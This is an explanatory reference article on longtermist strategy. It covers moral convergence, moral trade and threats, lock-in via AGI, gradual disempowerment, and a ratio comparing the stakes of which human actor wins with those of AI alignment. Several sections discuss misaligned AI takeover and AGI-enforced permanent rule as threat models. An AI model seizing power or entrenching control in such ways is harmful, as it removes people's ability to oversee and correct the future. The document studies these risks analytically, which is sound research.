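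### The case for expecting more agreement

People who expect more convergence can cite their own experience of reflection. They often reach conclusions that their earlier selves would have found persuasive, and they tend to move toward the views of intelligent people who have thought about a question for longer. This suggests that humans share some moral assumptions and some methods for improving on them. But conformity could explain part of this pattern, and the pattern mostly concerns familiar questions, not which new kinds of experience to create.

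Well-informed people might also agree in practice without sharing the same intuitions. If each knew that the others were equally rational, she might treat her own intuitions as weak evidence and follow the average view. This makes sense if they are all trying to discover the same moral truth. But if each is trying to find out what she herself would value, other people's intuitions are much less informative, so this reply is weaker against the antirealist half of the dilemma.

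Values can also be less fragile if they include respect for other people's values. Someone who wants others to get what they want will see more value in the futures they consider ideal, even if she would have chosen differently. Such a leader could leave room for many ways of life without first deciding which was best. Whether that would be enough depends on how much room she left and how much the people who used it would value what is best.

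A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected to a stronger conclusion some might draw, that each of us is worse off whenever we share the world with more powerful beings whose values differ from ours. If that were true, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, yet the commenter doubts that anyone would be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of eight billion. This is a good reason not to treat everyone with different values as a threat. But other people benefit us now largely through work, trade and invention, which are useful whatever we want, so these benefits are little evidence of whether we would like what those people did with a galaxy.

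### What could still get in the way

Even if people would converge under good conditions, they might never reach those conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that competition could determine the future without anyone choosing it, even if nearly everyone had the same moral view. People might also become permanently stuck with a false belief that spreads easily and discourages further thought. Or early decisions could bind later generations before people had worked out what to aim for.

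A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argued that self-modification, the redesign of descendants and evolutionary pressure on beliefs would make future humans very different from us, and concluded that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. This follows only if departures from present human values are as likely to be bad as good. A realist might hope that some of these changes would come from reflection and lead toward the truth, but has no reason to expect that of evolutionary pressure, which favors beliefs that spread, whether or not they are true.

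### Reaching the target by accident

Perhaps the future could go well without anyone aiming at what is best. A ship's crew who care only about their wages can still reach their destination, provided they are paid for doing their jobs. Humanity has likewise become far richer over the past few centuries, although few people were trying to enrich the whole world. Most wanted money for themselves and their families, and trade made others richer too.

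Self-interest could produce a near-best future in the same way only if what is best for each person added up to what is best overall. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how this might happen if the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it and having a good experience tends to make you recognize that it is good. People looking for the best lives for themselves might then all discover the same wonderful experiences. But the best experiences may be impossible for anything like a human mind, just as a human can't know what it is like to be a bat without ceasing to be human. Self-interested people would have no reason to create other beings who could have those experiences.

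On other views the connection is even weaker. A self-interested person has no reason to create happy people who would do nothing for her, and she may have a reason to create miserable servants who would be useful to her. She may destroy nature or beauty when nobody benefits from keeping it, even if it is valuable in itself. She may even miss what is best for herself. If hedonism is true, for example, she might still refuse, perhaps reasonably, to become a machine for producing pleasure.

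Another possibility is that good things are useful for almost any purpose. Whatever people want in the future, they will probably acquire knowledge, build complex systems and satisfy at least some of their own preferences. If these things are good in themselves, an ambitious civilization will create a lot of value without trying to. But people usually produce less of something when they want it only as a means to something else. Someone who wants books only to become well-read will own far fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible.

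## Could bargaining between people with different values close the gap?

A few people who aim at what is best might be enough to bring about a mostly-great future, if everyone else is willing to bargain with them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call this the most likely route to such a future if only a narrow range of possible futures would qualify. They say this minority could be as small as one person in a million, weighted by power.

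Such deals are a form of moral trade, which *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead, which they both like. Neither changes their mind about guns, but each thinks the deal makes the world better.

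### Dividing up the galaxies

Suppose most people think a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians could use all the other reachable galaxies for whatever they think best. The utilitarians would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion, so both groups would get nearly everything they want. Even a small minority might get this deal by trading its share of nearby resources for distant galaxies that the majority barely values.

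This deal works because the two groups care about different places. Groups could also trade if some wanted resources soon and others were happy to wait, or if some wanted a safe minimum and others would gamble on galaxies that aliens may already have settled. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse notes that people whose values others could satisfy with few resources could be confident of getting a great future by their own standards. He and MacAskill think society should set aside the small share that these values need.

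Ord considers mistrust the main practical obstacle. In another of his examples, Paul becomes a vegetarian and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. She has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Superintelligent AI might solve the first problem with unbreakable contracts and make negotiation very easy. The second problem is harder, because someone might even start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

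### When both sides want everything

Trade does much less for two groups with linear views. Suppose one group controls 1% of all resources and the other controls 99%. Each values only one specific use of resources, and the two uses differ. The groups agree about time and risk, and care equally about every galaxy. Without a deal, the minority gets 1% of its best possible future and the majority gets 99% of its own. Any deal that gave the minority more than 1% would leave the majority with less than 99%, so the majority would refuse and the minority would stay at 1%.

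A hybrid good, a single use of resources that serves both sides, could improve on this. Hedonists who want bliss and objective-list theorists who want wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each side considers the hybrid 90% as good as its own favorite use. The majority would agree to put at most 10% of all resources into the hybrid and the rest into its favorite. At that limit, it would get 0.90 from its favorite and 0.09 from the hybrid, for the same total of 0.99 it had before. The minority would get 0.09, up from 0.01. If the hybrid were 99% as good, the minority could get as much as 0.99, but if it were only half as good, the minority would gain nothing.

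Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrids this good exist for linear views, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two linear traders who start with a galaxy each can at most double what they get, and only if a hybrid is almost perfect for both. A hundredfold gain would require one good that is nearly ideal for a hundred value systems.

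Groups with similar views may have the least to trade. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy them both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist.

So if the right view is linear, its share of resources before trade is crucial. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in *N* is altruistic, altruists will make up about ten in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. With one altruist in 1,000 people, that is 1%. People without linear preferences might gladly sell their distant galaxies, but the altruists would have to bid against people who want to collect galaxies or fill them with copies of themselves. If all the bidders were equally rich, the altruists would end up with about 1% of what was for sale, and they would still have to agree with one another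 about how to use it.

More people may develop linear preferences as they become rich enough to satisfy their other wants, which is a reason to bargain early. Another reason, given in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), is that some mutually beneficial deals depend on both sides being uncertain about the future. For example, two rivals with equal chances of controlling everything might both prefer a guaranteed half, but once one of them had won, the winner would have no reason to share. But people who make deals before thinking hard about their values may give up what they would later care about most.

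### Why a few threats could outweigh the gains

Binding commitments also make threats more credible. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice weren't there. By contrast, both sides prefer a fair trade to no dealings.

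Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too, so well-informed people have reason to avoid it. But if Alice commits to carrying out a threat and Bob commits to never giving in, each before learning of the other's commitment, the threatened harm happens even though neither wanted it.

Even a small share of resources spent on executed threats could do enormous damage. Suppose 1% of all resources go to executed threats and the other 99% to the best possible use. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads weigh ten times as much, it scores 0.89. If they weigh a hundred times as much, it scores −0.01, which is worse than extinction, and the threats would more than cancel the gains from a deal that had raised a group from 1% of its best future to 99%.

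Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who make them. Laws against blackmail and extortion don't cover every threat that would destroy value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with different values would all accept a stable rule that covered the rest. They also say they haven't studied the subject deeply. Researchers publish little about it, partly because publicity might make threats more common, so there is no good public estimate of how large the problem would be.

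### What trade achieves on each theory

The table shows whether Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade to produce a mostly-great future under each type of theory. The bounded theories here are those with a low limit on humanity's own contribution.

| Type of theory | With some executed threats | Without executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, goods and bads summed jointly, bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
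| Bounded, summed jointly, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, goods and bads summed separately | Unlikely, with a total value of zero or less | Likely |
| Linear, bads not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views want compatible things | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Linear, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely, with the same exception |

Preventing threats therefore helps under most of the theories, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it would be worth trying hard to do, even if it required considerable sacrifices.

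The right-hand column's entry for separate summing seems too optimistic. On such a theory, one miserable star system can spoil a flourishing universe, so even without threats, traders would have to pay every cruel or careless owner to stop. The last few owners could demand a very high price, and others might become cruel to get paid, like the man who starts eating meat. It would then be hard to tell whether an owner was offering to stop or threatening to continue.

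### Who can bargain, and what the rules allow

Trade can help a moral view only if somebody with resources holds it. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would come to hold the right view, and that power goes to a random group of people. A group of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a person, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and a group of 10,000 is almost certain to include one. Real leaders aren't a random sample, and if they all rose through the same party or company, adding more of them may bring in few new views. People outside the group could still try to persuade its members, but if AI did all the useful work, they would have little to trade.

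Spreading power widely doesn't help if a majority can ban what a minority values. Suppose 60 people mildly dislike some use of distant galaxies and 40 people think it is the best thing anyone could do. If the 40 can use their own galaxies as they like, they will go ahead, and if they need the others' consent, they can probably trade for it. But in a simple vote the 60 win, however little they care. People may also vote mainly to show loyalty to their group. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that a procedure for giving people what they want can produce very different results from one that combines their best guesses about what is right.

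### Goods that people would fund only together

People with little to trade may still share a weak interest in the same thing. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. None of them values it enough to pay for it alone, but they would all prefer that everyone paid.

Forethought's main example is a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with simulations of herself or with something everyone values, such as happy civilizations. Suppose the simulations are worth 1,000 to her, a galaxy of happy civilizations is worth 1, and other people's simulations are worth nothing. If the owners each decide alone, they choose simulations and each get 1,000. If they all switch to happy civilizations, each gets 1,000,000. In general, if *N* equally rich people each value their private use of resources *r* times as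 much as a use everyone values, they all gain by switching together whenever *N* is greater than *r*.

Linear preferences make other kinds of trade difficult but suit this kind well, provided there are enough people. In another example, ten billion people share $100 trillion and value their private projects five billion times as much as the shared good. If they coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good. If they don't, they spend nothing on it. A dictator with the same preferences who owned everything would also spend nothing on it, as would four billion people, even with perfect coordination.

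Bargaining can fail because each person would most like everyone else to pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If only 90% have to sign, people are tempted to leave it to others. Forethought models a contract of this kind that asks 100 million people for $1 each and would give each a benefit worth $900. In the model, the chance that enough people sign is only 0.001%. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it.

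For this reason, Forethought favors governments that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for. But a government that can tax everyone for a common project can probably also ban a minority's project.

Spreading power can also reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose each person spends a fixed amount on private wants before giving anything away. A dictator sets aside that amount for one person, while a large population sets it aside for everyone, leaving less for shared goods. If people instead always give the same fraction of their income to moral causes, as many roughly seem to do today, neither coordination nor a wider distribution of power changes how much those causes receive.

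A bigger doubt is whether people would pool their resources for the right good. A nationalist who values national benefits 100 times as much as universal ones would rather pool her money with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. Other groups might spend their share on vast nature preserves or on excessive punishment of wrongdoers. If people disagree about which new kinds of experience are best, they may agree only on flourishing lives much like their own. Suppose such lives are 5% as good, per unit of resources, as the best use on the correct linear view. A universe devoted to them would have only 5% of the best possible value, though that is five times what the linear minority could achieve alone with 1% of resources.

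One argument suggests that even a dictator might fund shared goods. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models the idea that people can benefit by cooperating with similar agents who have different values, even in parts of the universe too distant for either to affect the other. If a dictator pays for something that many such agents value, her choice is evidence that others who think like her are doing the same. If she keeps the money, that is evidence that they are keeping theirs, so she can't expect to free-ride. But this gives her a reason to pay only if she accepts such evidence as a reason to act, and if enough distant agents think like her and share some of her values.

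### How much it still matters who wins

Bargaining makes the winner's own values matter least when those values are easy to satisfy and other people keep some resources. Suppose two leaders both want only a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way. The first leaves 1% of all resources to people with other values and lets them trade for the distant galaxies. The second keeps everything and bans settlement beyond the Milky Way. If those people hold the right linear view and nobody outbids them, the first leader's future scores close to 1 on that view, while the second's scores no more than one 20-billionth.

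If the winner has a linear view and no good hybrid exists, leaving 1% of resources to others gives them about 1% of what they want. A winner with the right linear view would then produce a future up to a hundred times as good as a winner with the wrong one. Shared goods could narrow that difference if enough people hold power and can make one another contribute.

Will MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% for Flourishing already allows for deals between people with different values. He judges that these deals raise it comfortably above 1%, but he sets aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale when he makes that judgment, so it doesn't account for the worst that could happen if people carried out their threats.

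## Would the first winner's values last?

Which humans first control superintelligent AI can matter for billions of years only if their choices keep shaping the future. Past rulers rarely had such lasting influence. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Within a few years, her successor, Elizabeth I, had outlawed the Mass and was punishing people who missed Anglican services. If all such influence eventually fades, extinction may be the only event this century that could change the very distant future.

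In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that this objection would also weaken the long-run case against AI takeover, a result most people who make the objection would not like. An AI that seized power would probably build a civilization of its own, so a takeover is bad in the long run only if that civilization would be worse than a human one. Anyone willing to make that judgment has no obvious reason not to judge whether a world led by the United States would be better or worse than one led by China.

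Even human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilization if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of eventually settling the region. On those figures, it would stay empty only about a quarter of the time. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if nothing would replace us.

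MacAskill uses the term "lock-in" sparingly because it suggests a society that can't change, and he worries just as much about rulers who could change their society but never do. He prefers the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in *AGI and Lock-in*. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if there was real uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then, and much less afterward. By this definition, a society can keep changing after lock-in, as long as the range of possible long-run outcomes has narrowed.

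### What a winner could fix in place

Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, their heirs wanted other things, and rebels, foreign rivals and new inventions upset their plans. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, could remove most of these obstacles within years or decades.

The most direct method is to have AI enforce a constitution. A dominant power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal, then make every military and police robot obey the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, in case someone destroyed one. As the working systems learned and changed, officials could reload the original and check their goals against it. A single country could do this within its borders, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the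 same way. In principle, the arrangement could last indefinitely. Checking against the original would keep the enforcer's goals from drifting, but it wouldn't help if the people who wrote the constitution failed to foresee what their rules would require in a society of digital minds.

Very long lives would keep the same rulers in place. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. With maintenance, such minds could run unchanged for millions of years, and medicine might stop biological rulers from aging. A long-lived ruler could still change her mind, but precise self-modification might prevent that. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would ever change his mind. Someone else might give himself a desire to obey a teacher and a desire to keep that desire,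 which would make the choice very hard to undo.

Rulers could also design their successors. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and whoever builds them will choose their values. A dictator could create citizens who sincerely approve of the regime, and then wouldn't need to spy on them. Values could also stop changing without a dictator, if each generation designed the next to share its moral views. Moral progress may depend partly on young people who never absorbed their elders' opinions, so designing the young could end it.

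Concentrated global power removes rivals who might force a change in values. It doesn't itself fix the holder's values, but it gives the holder time to use the other methods. Technology could have a similar effect once there is little left to invent, because new discoveries would no longer overturn the existing order. Superintelligent planning would also help rulers avoid careless mistakes.

The first claims on space fix who owns what, perhaps forever. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems are easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to cross many light-years in plain view. The defender could move its resources unpredictably, surround the system with dust that would wreck anything arriving near the speed of light, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker had come for. The race to claim star systems could start early, because a few minutes or hours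 of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other reachable galaxies. If a government auctioned star systems instead of leaving them to whoever arrived first, the richest bidders would get them. Owners could still trade and new ideas could spread among them, so MacAskill doesn't count secure borders alone as lock-in.

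### From ten years to a billion

A winner needn't have all these tools on the first day, because short-term control can turn into permanent control. MacAskill (2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. A world government might secure its position for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more.

The government's chance of lasting depends on how quickly its risk of failure falls. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of success. The government would then have a 35% chance of completing ten steps, which would last more than 10,000 years. It would have a 6% chance of completing twenty-seven steps, which would last more than a billion years. That is still a substantial chance for so long a rule, but the chance of lasting forever would be zero. If the risk of failure instead halved at every step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%,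 the government would have an 81% chance of lasting forever. MacAskill notes in a footnote that, for a government to have any chance of lasting forever, its total risk added up over all future time must be finite. This requires the yearly risk to more than halve each time the government's age doubles. In the first case it exactly halves, which is just too slow.

MacAskill mostly describes how likely each mechanism is with phrases like "reasonably likely" instead of numbers. He thinks advanced AI will more likely than not cause explosive technological and industrial growth, and he cites forecasts from the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Overall, he estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

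A fall of a third in the variance would mean that the best possible forecast at the end of the century had a correlation of about 0.58 with how the future finally turned out. That is a great deal of influence for one century, though two-thirds of the variance would remain. The estimate is a personal judgment, not the output of a model. It also covers other factors, such as the rules for dividing up space, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who wins.

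### Values that freeze, drift or improve

Who wins first matters most if the winner's values become fixed immediately, because those values, including any mistaken ones, then govern everything that follows.

If values drift without direction, the first winner's influence fades. Suppose the difference between the futures two possible winners would produce shrinks by 1% every century. Half of it would be gone after about 7,000 years, and less than 1% would be left after 50,000, a very short time compared with the life of a galaxy. But the drift may stop sooner. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. If the drift in this example stopped after 1,000 years, 90% of the difference would remain. If values drifted much faster before they settled, whoever held power when they settled would matter more than whoever held it first.

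Reflection can also make the first winner less important, but only if it would lead different winners to similar conclusions. If people who reflect carefully still disagree widely, the winner's starting views could determine their final ones, even if their opinions changed completely. This is why MacAskill counts a method for changing one's values as part of the values that might persist.

People disagree about whether such change would be an improvement. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that moral progress is partly an illusion, since people judge the past by present values. By the same measure, future values should look worse the further they move from ours. He therefore wants to lock in present values, but abstractly enough that many details could still change. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that if there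 are objective moral facts, this would be like freezing natural science in the year 1000. Duvenaud answered that even if such facts exist, nothing ensures that our successors will care about them. His answer is a good reason to protect the ability to reflect, but it doesn't show that we should protect our present conclusions.

### Changes of mind and palace coups

A dictator might tire of ruling, hand over power, or reflect and come to want something else. MacAskill accepts that global dictatorship wouldn't make one particular future certain. But most people who hold power want to keep it, because power helps them protect whatever they care about. A dictator also never has to answer a critic. And a ruler with millions of years to change her mind may see her future self as a threat to her present goals, which would give her a reason to modify herself early to preserve them.

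Rebellion by ordinary people looks much less likely once machines do the fighting, but a coup may become easier. Today, a coup leader has to win over many soldiers and officers. Duvenaud points out that with an automated army, it may be enough to control the few accounts that give the robots their orders. AI loyal to a constitution rather than to a person might prevent such a coup, but only if the ruler had installed it before she had reason to distrust her staff.

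The historical evidence on whether the first winner's values would last is mixed. MacAskill's list of purges by Hitler, Stalin, Pol Pot and others shows how often people in power try to entrench themselves. But most of those regimes fell within decades, so the case for permanence depends on technology that nobody has yet used for this purpose.

### When competition decides

Even if no ruler relents and nobody rebels, society might still develop in a way that nobody chose. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, the state and culture serve human interests largely because they depend on people. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, who spend it on things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and even harmful ideologies need living followers. As AI takes over these roles, that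 dependence ends. Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result, since a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

Competition then makes this hard to resist. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps humans in charge of its defense may fall behind its rivals. Attempts to correct one system can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, it protects their incomes but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this can happen while every AI system does what its operators ask. The operators get what they want in the short run, but society as a whole moves toward whatever is most competitive, which Duvenaud expects to be growth for its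 own sake.

Their historical example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position. It shows that ownership and connections may not be enough to keep power when the source of wealth changes. But the aristocrats had no superintelligent advisers to warn them, and they never commanded the entrepreneurs.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that most people could lose influence in this way, but questions whether the process would go on to disempower everyone. A few dozen people might control the leading countries and AI companies. If they had solved alignment, truthful AI assistants could warn them that their rivalry was heading for disaster, and they would have strong reason to stop. If the process did stop there, ordinary people would have lost power to a small elite, whose values would matter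 more than before.

Duvenaud agrees that good advice from AI is the best reason for hope, but he doubts that it will be enough, because people often see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* was unsure, and said the answer depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, or they might rush to make binding commitments before the other side could, leaving no room for a settlement.

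Humans have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly, and Duvenaud expects the ability to coordinate to grow while human influence shrinks. Human values could shape a binding global agreement if it comes before humans lose too much influence. He expects the gradual loss of influence to end in something faster, such as a coup. The first actor to control superintelligent AI might then not be the one whose values last.

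The strength of this objection depends heavily on how complete the victory is. A company with a six-month lead would still have many competitors to push it away from its original values, while a government that ruled the whole world would have none.

### How much of the difference survives

These doubts work like a discount on the actor gap, the difference in value between futures led by two human actors who both have aligned AI. In the simplest case, the winner's values either last or give way to something equally good whoever won first. Then

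lasting actor gap = probability that the winner's values last × actor gap if they last

Suppose one actor's values would produce a future worth 0.40 if they lasted, and another's would produce one worth 0.05. The gap of 0.35 shrinks to 0.28 if the winner's values have an 80% chance of lasting, and to 0.07 if the chance is 20%.

The two actors' values may also differ in how likely they are to last. An actor who shares power and welcomes criticism is less likely to impose her present values forever than one who doesn't. Suppose the better actor's values have a 20% chance of lasting, the worse actor's have an 80% chance, and whatever replaces either is worth 0.10. The better actor's victory is then worth 0.16 and the worse actor's 0.06, a difference of 0.10.

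The winner may also affect what replaces their values. For example, two leaders might each have values that would produce a future worth 0.05. One makes his values permanent. The other keeps the peace while people argue and learn, then gives up power to a society that builds a future worth 0.30. Her victory is worth 0.25 more than his, even though her values don't last.

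## Comparing the choice of human actor with success at alignment

Two human actors might build very different futures, but the difference in value could still be small compared with the loss if a misaligned AI took over. Comparing that difference with that loss requires estimating the value of three futures, one for each human actor with aligned AI and one for a misaligned AI.

### Why the 36-fold figure doesn't answer the question

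In MacAskill's illustrative figures, perfecting Flourishing gains 36 times as much as making survival certain. This doesn't imply that picking the right leader matters 36 times as much as solving alignment.

Surviving differs from the probability that alignment succeeds because some AI takeovers count as Surviving. If a misaligned AI's future were worth 1% of a best feasible one, preventing it would raise Flourishing rather than Surviving. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill estimated the risk of a near-worthless future at a little below the 20% in his example.

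Flourishing also depends on much more than who wins. Raising it from 10% to 100% would require dividing space well, treating digital minds well and preventing threats. Replacing one leader with another might change very little about how these are handled.

### A ratio of two gaps

The following measure is this reference's own. Suppose that if alignment succeeds, two human actors are equally likely to control the first superintelligent AI. Let A be the value of the better actor's future, B the value of the other's, and M the value of a misaligned AI's future. The actor gap is A − B. The alignment gap is the average value of the two human-led futures minus M. Dividing one by the other gives

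R = (A − B) / ((A + B)/2 − M)

When R is 1, replacing the worse human leader with the better one gains as much value as replacing a misaligned AI with an aligned one whose leader is chosen by a coin toss.

| A | B | M | Actor gap (points) | Alignment gap (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 10 | 85 | 0.12 |
| 0.12% | 0.10% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1% | 0% | 9 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
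| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |

If the misaligned AI's future is worthless and neither human-led future is worse than that, R can't be more than 2. It reaches 2 only if the worse leader's future is worthless too. It equals 1 exactly when A is three times B, because both gaps are then 2B. The limit depends on the coin toss. If the better actor had only a one-in-five chance of winning, the average human-led future would be worse and the limit would rise to 5.

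R is 18 in the bottom row because the worse leader's future is worse than the misaligned AI's. If the two actors are equally likely to win and alignment helps on average, R can exceed 2 only in this case. The actor gap is nine points whether M is 0% or 5%, and R is higher at 5% because alignment achieves less on average. A very high R therefore doesn't mean that the choice of leader matters more in absolute terms. If M were 5.5%, the alignment gap would be zero and R would be undefined.

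R also doesn't measure how much of each problem is left to solve. Take the case where the futures are worth 10%, 1% and 0%, and suppose alignment has an 80% chance of success and the two human actors are equally likely to win if it succeeds. Making alignment certain would gain 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1 points. Ensuring that the better actor wins whenever alignment succeeds would gain 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 points. If alignment had only a 50% chance, the gains would be 2.75 and 2.25 points, so alignment would be the larger problem even though R is still 1.6.

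The numbers used for A and B should already account for bargaining and for the chance that the winner's values won't last. Suppose that, for each leader, there is a 50% chance that their values don't last and the future is worth 4%. The human-led futures are then worth 7% and 2.5% instead of 10% and 1%, and R falls from 1.6 to 0.95.

### When a narrow target makes the winner matter

Futures worth 90% and 80% of the possible value suggest that eutopia is easy to reach, and futures worth 0.12% and 0.10% suggest that it is extremely hard, but R is almost the same in both cases. In the second case, more than 99.8% of the possible value is lost whichever leader wins. A fussy theory of value therefore doesn't make the choice of leader important unless there is also a large relative difference between the leaders' futures.

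Mistakes the leaders share don't create such a difference. Suppose their futures would be worth 12% and 10%, but both leaders neglect something that divides these values by 100. If the misaligned AI's future is worthless, the gap between the leaders' futures and the gap between their futures and the AI's both shrink a hundredfold, so R doesn't change.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that if value is the product of hundreds of factors, an average future might have only about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Work on Flourishing could then be astronomically more important than work on survival. Even so, in a choice between two equally likely human actors, R couldn't exceed 2 if the misaligned AI's future was worthless and neither human actor's future was worse than that. Most of the potential gains from Flourishing would come from correcting mistakes that both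 actors make.

The five-factor model can show how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose two leaders each get an independent score on every factor, with any score between 0 and 1 equally likely. There is about a 71% chance that one leader's future is worth at least three times the other's, which makes R at least 1 if M is zero. If the leaders share four scores and differ only on the fifth, the chance is 33% (both figures are this reference's calculations). So this kind of fussiness makes the winner important if different leaders would make different mistakes. Leaders with similar backgrounds may make many of the same mistakes, especially on questions that almost nobody has thought about.

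### Futures worse than extinction

The comparison changes if someone might build a future worse than extinction. Forethought's supplement to the series assumes that Flourishing is positive, because if it were negative, reducing the chance of survival would be an improvement. MacAskill gives two reasons for concentrating on making good futures better. He expects people to create bad things less often than they miss opportunities to create good ones. He also thinks the risk of astronomical suffering is hard to reduce, and notes that many people concerned with it have concluded they are "clueless". He is far from certain that making good futures better is the right priority.

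How much two leaders differ doesn't depend on how hard it is to reduce such a risk, and even a rare disaster can dominate an average. Suppose A is 10% and M is 0%. The other leader would probably build a future worth 1%, but has a 1-in-20 chance of building one worth −100%, as bad as the best feasible future is good. B is then 0.95 × 1% − 0.05 × 100%, or about −4%, and R is 4.7.

The result also depends on how much weight harms get relative to goods. Suppose the worse leader's future gets 5% of the best feasible value from good uses of resources, but 2% of resources go to cruelty. Suppose also that, before any extra weight, the cruelty does as much harm as those resources could have done good. If harms and goods count equally, B is 3% and R is 1.1. If harms count four times as much, which is the bottom of MacAskill's range, B is −3% and R is 3.7.

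At ten times, the top of his range, B is −15% and the average human-led future is worth −2.5%. The misaligned AI's future is worth zero, so alignment would do harm on average. But the better leader's future would still be the best of the three, so keeping the cruel leader from power would be far more valuable than preventing alignment.

If the misaligned AI is the one likely to cause suffering, alignment matters more. With A at 10%, B at 1% and M at −20%, R falls to 0.35.

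Forethought's supplement also describes a less obvious way M could be negative. An AI that filled space with worthless structures might displace aliens who would have used those resources well. The supplement therefore suggests measuring value relative to a takeover by non-sentient AI with a valueless goal, such as making paperclips. R is the same from any starting point because it depends only on differences in value. Suppose aliens would have produced 2 percentage points of value, and any civilization from Earth would displace them equally. Futures worth 10%, 1% and 0% are then worth 8%, −1% and −2%, and R is still 1.6.

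### Who would come to agree with whom?

Realistic values for A, B and M depend partly on which kinds of minds would come to share a moral view and act on it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three scenarios, all under good conditions for reflection:

- **No convergence:** beings with different preferences almost never end up with the same view.
- **Human-only convergence:** humans generally come to agree with one another, but AIs and aliens generally don't come to agree with them.
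- **Broad convergence:** a reasonably high fraction of humans, AIs and aliens come to agree.

Human-only convergence is a common view, and if true, it would make alignment far more important than the choice of leader. Carlsmith says some people worried about AI takeover get frustrated when someone asks whom the AI should be aligned with, because to them it is like fighting over a poisoned banana. He agrees that the question can divide people and encourage a race, and that it won't matter if everyone dies.

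But Carlsmith also questions why reflection would bring human values together if it drives AI values apart. Perhaps people would agree because their selfish wants would eventually be fully satisfied. If so, he asks whether someone could build AIs whose wants would be too.

For a similar reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill find convergence among humans alone less plausible than either almost no convergence or convergence among many kinds of minds. They argue that shared human preferences aren't specific enough to lead everyone to a very narrow target, so something about the world would have to do so, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view or good experiences that reveal their own value. Either could influence AIs as well.

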